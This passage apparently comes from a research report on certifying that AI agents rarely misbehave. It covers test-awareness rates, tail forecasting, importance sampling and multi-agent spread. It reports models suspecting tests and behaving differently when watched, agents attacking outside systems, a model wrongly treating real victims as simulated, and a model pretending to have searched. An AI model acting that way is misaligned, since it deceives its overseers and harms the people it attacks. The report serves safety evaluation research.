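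Tests can also come too late. Developers often let outside evaluators examine only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model still in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

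Auditing agents one at a time also misses how they influence each other. However, Magistrali and Shani used records of a group's normal operation to predict how it would respond to attackers.

Unrepresentative tests matter more under some rules than others. If an audit misses a context that occurs once in 10,000 uses, its estimate of an average can be wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points, provided that no member can move the average far. Missing that context also adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the risk of a wrong majority in a single vote. But in a million uses, the context occurs about 100 times, and a single occurrence may be enough to leak the key.

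### Models that suspect a test

An agent may work out that it is in a test even when testers give it realistic documents and tools. In one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

More models seem to suspect when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. This suspicion may also be most common where it does the most damage. Anthropic found that the older Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute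 for Security and Technology) notes that the rate was especially high in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, so how often this awareness affects its choices is more relevant than how often it occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge, using readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

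A simple worst case shows what is at stake. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and never suspects one in deployment. If it suspects a share *s* of the tests, only the others are informative, and the rule of three becomes

*p* < 3/((1 − *s*) · *m*).

With *s* = 96%, 10,000 clean tests count as only 400, and the upper limit on the rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. Certifying a million uses would take almost 1.5 billion clean tests instead of 58 million. These figures hold only if the unsuspected tests are typical of the rest. If they are mostly dull tasks with no temptation, they provide even less evidence.

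The worst case may be far from the truth. If a model suspects it is being tested as often during real work as during tests, and acts on that suspicion in the same way, it would behave the same in both settings and the audit would remain valid. Its validity depends on how much the model's conduct differs between tests and deployment, which a count of remarks voicing suspicion does not measure.

Suspecting a test can even make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it believes that no real person will be harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found some support for this when they recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But its justifications were invalid, and it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,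 that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. A model that can wrongly convince itself that real people are simulated might do the same in deployment.

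## Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

Certifying that a failure is very rare takes many clean tests, partly because each test records only a pass or a fail. Suppose the firm gives its model 1,000 documents and the model never leaks a key. Most of the documents may have had no chance of causing a leak, while one had a 5% chance, but the test records a pass for each. If the firm knew the probability for each document, it could see how close the model came to failing and use this to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the tests.

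### A probability for each query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to estimate rare behaviour from small tests. The method starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. For example, if a model answers the same query 1,000 times and three of the answers reveal a secret, the elicitation probability is about 0.3%.

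Write pᵢ for the elicitation probability of query *i*. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for the *n* queries that a model will receive in deployment:

- *Worst-query risk* is max(p₁, …, pₙ), the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold τ.
- *Aggregate risk* is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), the chance that at least one of the *n* answers shows the behaviour.

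These are a maximum, an average and an at-least-one rule, applied to queries instead of agents. The worst-query risk is the highest chance that any single query leaks a key, so it can be much lower than the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one query does. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 0.003% chance of causing a leak, the worst-query risk is 0.003% but the aggregate risk is 95%.

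Suppose the firm gives one document to 1,000 copies of its model, which differ only in their random word choices. A majority will almost certainly deviate if the document's elicitation probability is well above one half, and almost certainly won't if it is well below. With τ at one half, the behaviour frequency is therefore roughly the chance that a majority vote on a random document goes wrong. The chance that at least one copy leaks the key is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^1000 over all documents. As with the sandbox scenarios, the average rate alone isn't enough to calculate either chance.

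### Extending a line beyond the tests

A small test probably won't include the most dangerous query that the model will meet in deployment. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous that query will be from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
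3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of queries reaches each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares, ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* reaches, ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert this score back to a probability.

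Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a *Gumbel distribution*, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, even though no query in the test had a probability above 0.01%.

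Jones and colleagues tested whether small samples could predict rare behaviour in older Claude models, using AI-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time.

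The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates mainly from typical queries. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.8 | 4.0 |
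| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Typical queries were thus a poor guide to the worst ones, even with a continuous measurement for each query. The better method's estimates of worst-query risk were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. This takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

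Another experiment was closer to a population of agents with different jobs. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions, such as for a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But a model may act differently with real tools than it does when answering such questions.

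The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast assumes the tail stays close to a straight line well beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst results. If no test document contains a hidden instruction, for example, the forecast will apply only to documents without one. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random variation among the top scores tends to push the forecast upwards. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low, but operators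 cannot rely on this upward bias as a safety margin.

Both the rule of three and the forecast require representative tests. The forecast needs far fewer of them because it also makes an assumption about the shape of the tail, which the rule of three does not. A small test can check that assumption only within the range of results it covers.

### Counting failures from a less safe model

Measuring a small elicitation probability directly takes a great many answers, because nearly all of them are harmless. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed with *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events. They generate answers with a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

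Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, q(x) the probability that the less safe version gives it, and h(x) a judge's verdict, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With *k* answers from the less safe version, the estimate is

(1/*k*) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), for *i* from 1 to *k*.

The weight of an answer x is p(x)/q(x). If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

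Suppose the firm's model can leak the key by writing it normally or with spaces between the characters. The firm runs a less safe version 1,000 times on the same document.

| How the key leaks | Original model | Less safe version | Weight | Expected leaks in 1,000 runs | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 |
| With spaces | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 400 | 0.08 |

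The weighted counts add up to 0.1 leaks in 1,000 runs, so the estimate is 0.01%, which is the correct rate for the original model. The estimate would typically be off by about 3% of its value. The firm would need about 12.5 million runs of the original model to get the same precision.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the less safe version covers the ways in which the original can fail. Suppose another version writes the key normally in 50% of runs but with spaces in only 0.001%. In 99% of 1,000-run tests, no key with spaces appears, and the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the remaining tests, one key with spaces appears, with a weight of 8, and the estimate is about 80 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but a firm that runs one test will probably get a falsely reassuring estimate based on about 500 observed leaks.

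In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller than in the example. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. By the rule of three, it takes 30,000 tests in which the behaviour never occurs to show that its rate is below 1 in 10,000. But all 500 answers were to a single query, so an operator would have to repeat the procedure on many queries to learn how a model behaves in general.

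They also measured how much testing only one answer per request can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models and first took one *greedy* output per request, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy output | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
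|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B could arise even if the model rarely gave harmful answers. If every request had an elicitation probability of 0.013%, about 74% of them would produce a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most harmful rewording raised the estimate from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about a population of agents that will meet the same request in many forms.

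Estimates that cover many wordings are more useful. Angell and colleagues applied the formula for the worst of *n* harms to elicitation probabilities. Using 30% of the reworded requests, they accurately predicted how likely the worst of the remaining requests was to exceed various levels of risk. They split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new kinds of request.

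### The judge's own errors

Angell and colleagues used AI models as judges because there were so many answers to assess. A judge that is accurate enough for an ordinary audit may be far too unreliable for rare events. Suppose a judge misclassifies one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful. This hardly matters in an audit that finds 1% of answers harmful. But if a perfectly safe model answers each request 10,000 times, the judge will flag at least one answer as harmful for about 63% of the requests.

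Importance sampling can't correct a judge's false alarms, because it estimates how often the judge would call the original model's answers harmful. A judge can also miss real failures, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection. People could check the answers that contribute most to an estimate, which would catch false alarms but not harmful answers the judge had passed.

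### From single answers to agents

Angell and colleagues tested models that answer a single message without reasoning first. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the less safe version were 1% more likely than the original to choose each of the 1,000 tokens in a run, it would be about 21,000 times as likely to produce the whole run. Small differences per token can therefore give a few runs a very large influence on the estimate.

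*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) was motivated by rare actions by AI agents, such as deleting a company's database. The researchers trained a less safe version of the model to make the rare event more common, while penalising large departures from the original model. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training.

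However, the events were particular words appearing in texts of at most 50 tokens, written by two small models. When three words had to appear in a fixed order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than direct sampling. This fell to at most 196 times fewer when any order counted, because the less safe version had to cover more ways for the event to happen. Real agents may be harder still, because an agent can often reach the same harmful result through many sequences of steps.

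Importance sampling also causes many of the failures that it measures. In a text-only test, this produces harmful text, but an agent with working tools could delete real files or attack real systems. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer forecasting because it can work without any actual failures. They applied it to a simple agent that had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. Layouts with many traps were so rare that a test of 96 layouts usually contained none, but a deployment of 1,920 almost always contained at least one. As a result, the forecast was too low.

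They trained the agent to make its worst results easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. Training it only to do better at the task reduced the error by a factor of 15. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model, not the less safe version. They have it write many answers in parallel, pause it at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. They make extra copies of the likelier answers and drop others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor, but the method is then less efficient. They tested it on fixed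 prompts, but an operator could pause an agent's run in a similar way if they could copy the state of its tools.

All these methods need test queries that resemble those in deployment. OpenAI obtains such queries by taking past conversations with one model and having its successor write the next response (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). OpenAI's forecast rates for various kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

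The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, which is a particular problem for agents because their next step depends on what their tools return.

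They then tried to reproduce about 120,000 runs of coding agents inside OpenAI, with another model imitating the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the simulated runs became hard to tell from real ones. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

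Realistic queries also make a model less likely to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate afterwards. This is importance sampling applied to the queries instead of the answers.

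### When agents read one another's answers

These studies estimate the behaviour of one model or agent at a time. In a population that communicates, one agent's rare answer can become part of another agent's query. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face read message-board posts that were not part of their tasks, so a test built only from those tasks would have omitted the posts. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) models how risk passes from one step of an agent's work to the next, but it is designed to limit rare, serious failures, not to estimate how often they occur.

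Angell and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a formula for longer conversations in which a simulated user writes each new message. In principle, other agents could take the user's place, but the simulation would then have to reproduce their rare messages as well as their ordinary ones.

The effect of this gap depends on the combining rule. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.01% chance of deviating on its own, and seeing a deviant's message raises that chance to 60%. Extrapolating from tests of single agents would give a 9.5% chance that at least one agent deviates, which is correct because the first deviation happens before any agent can read a deviant's message. It would also give a practically zero chance that a majority deviates, but the actual chance is about 9.5% if everyone sees the first deviant's message. Even the estimate for the first deviation is correct only if the other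 agents' ordinary messages leave the rate unchanged, and there is reason to doubt that because the teams built worse sepsis software than single agents did.
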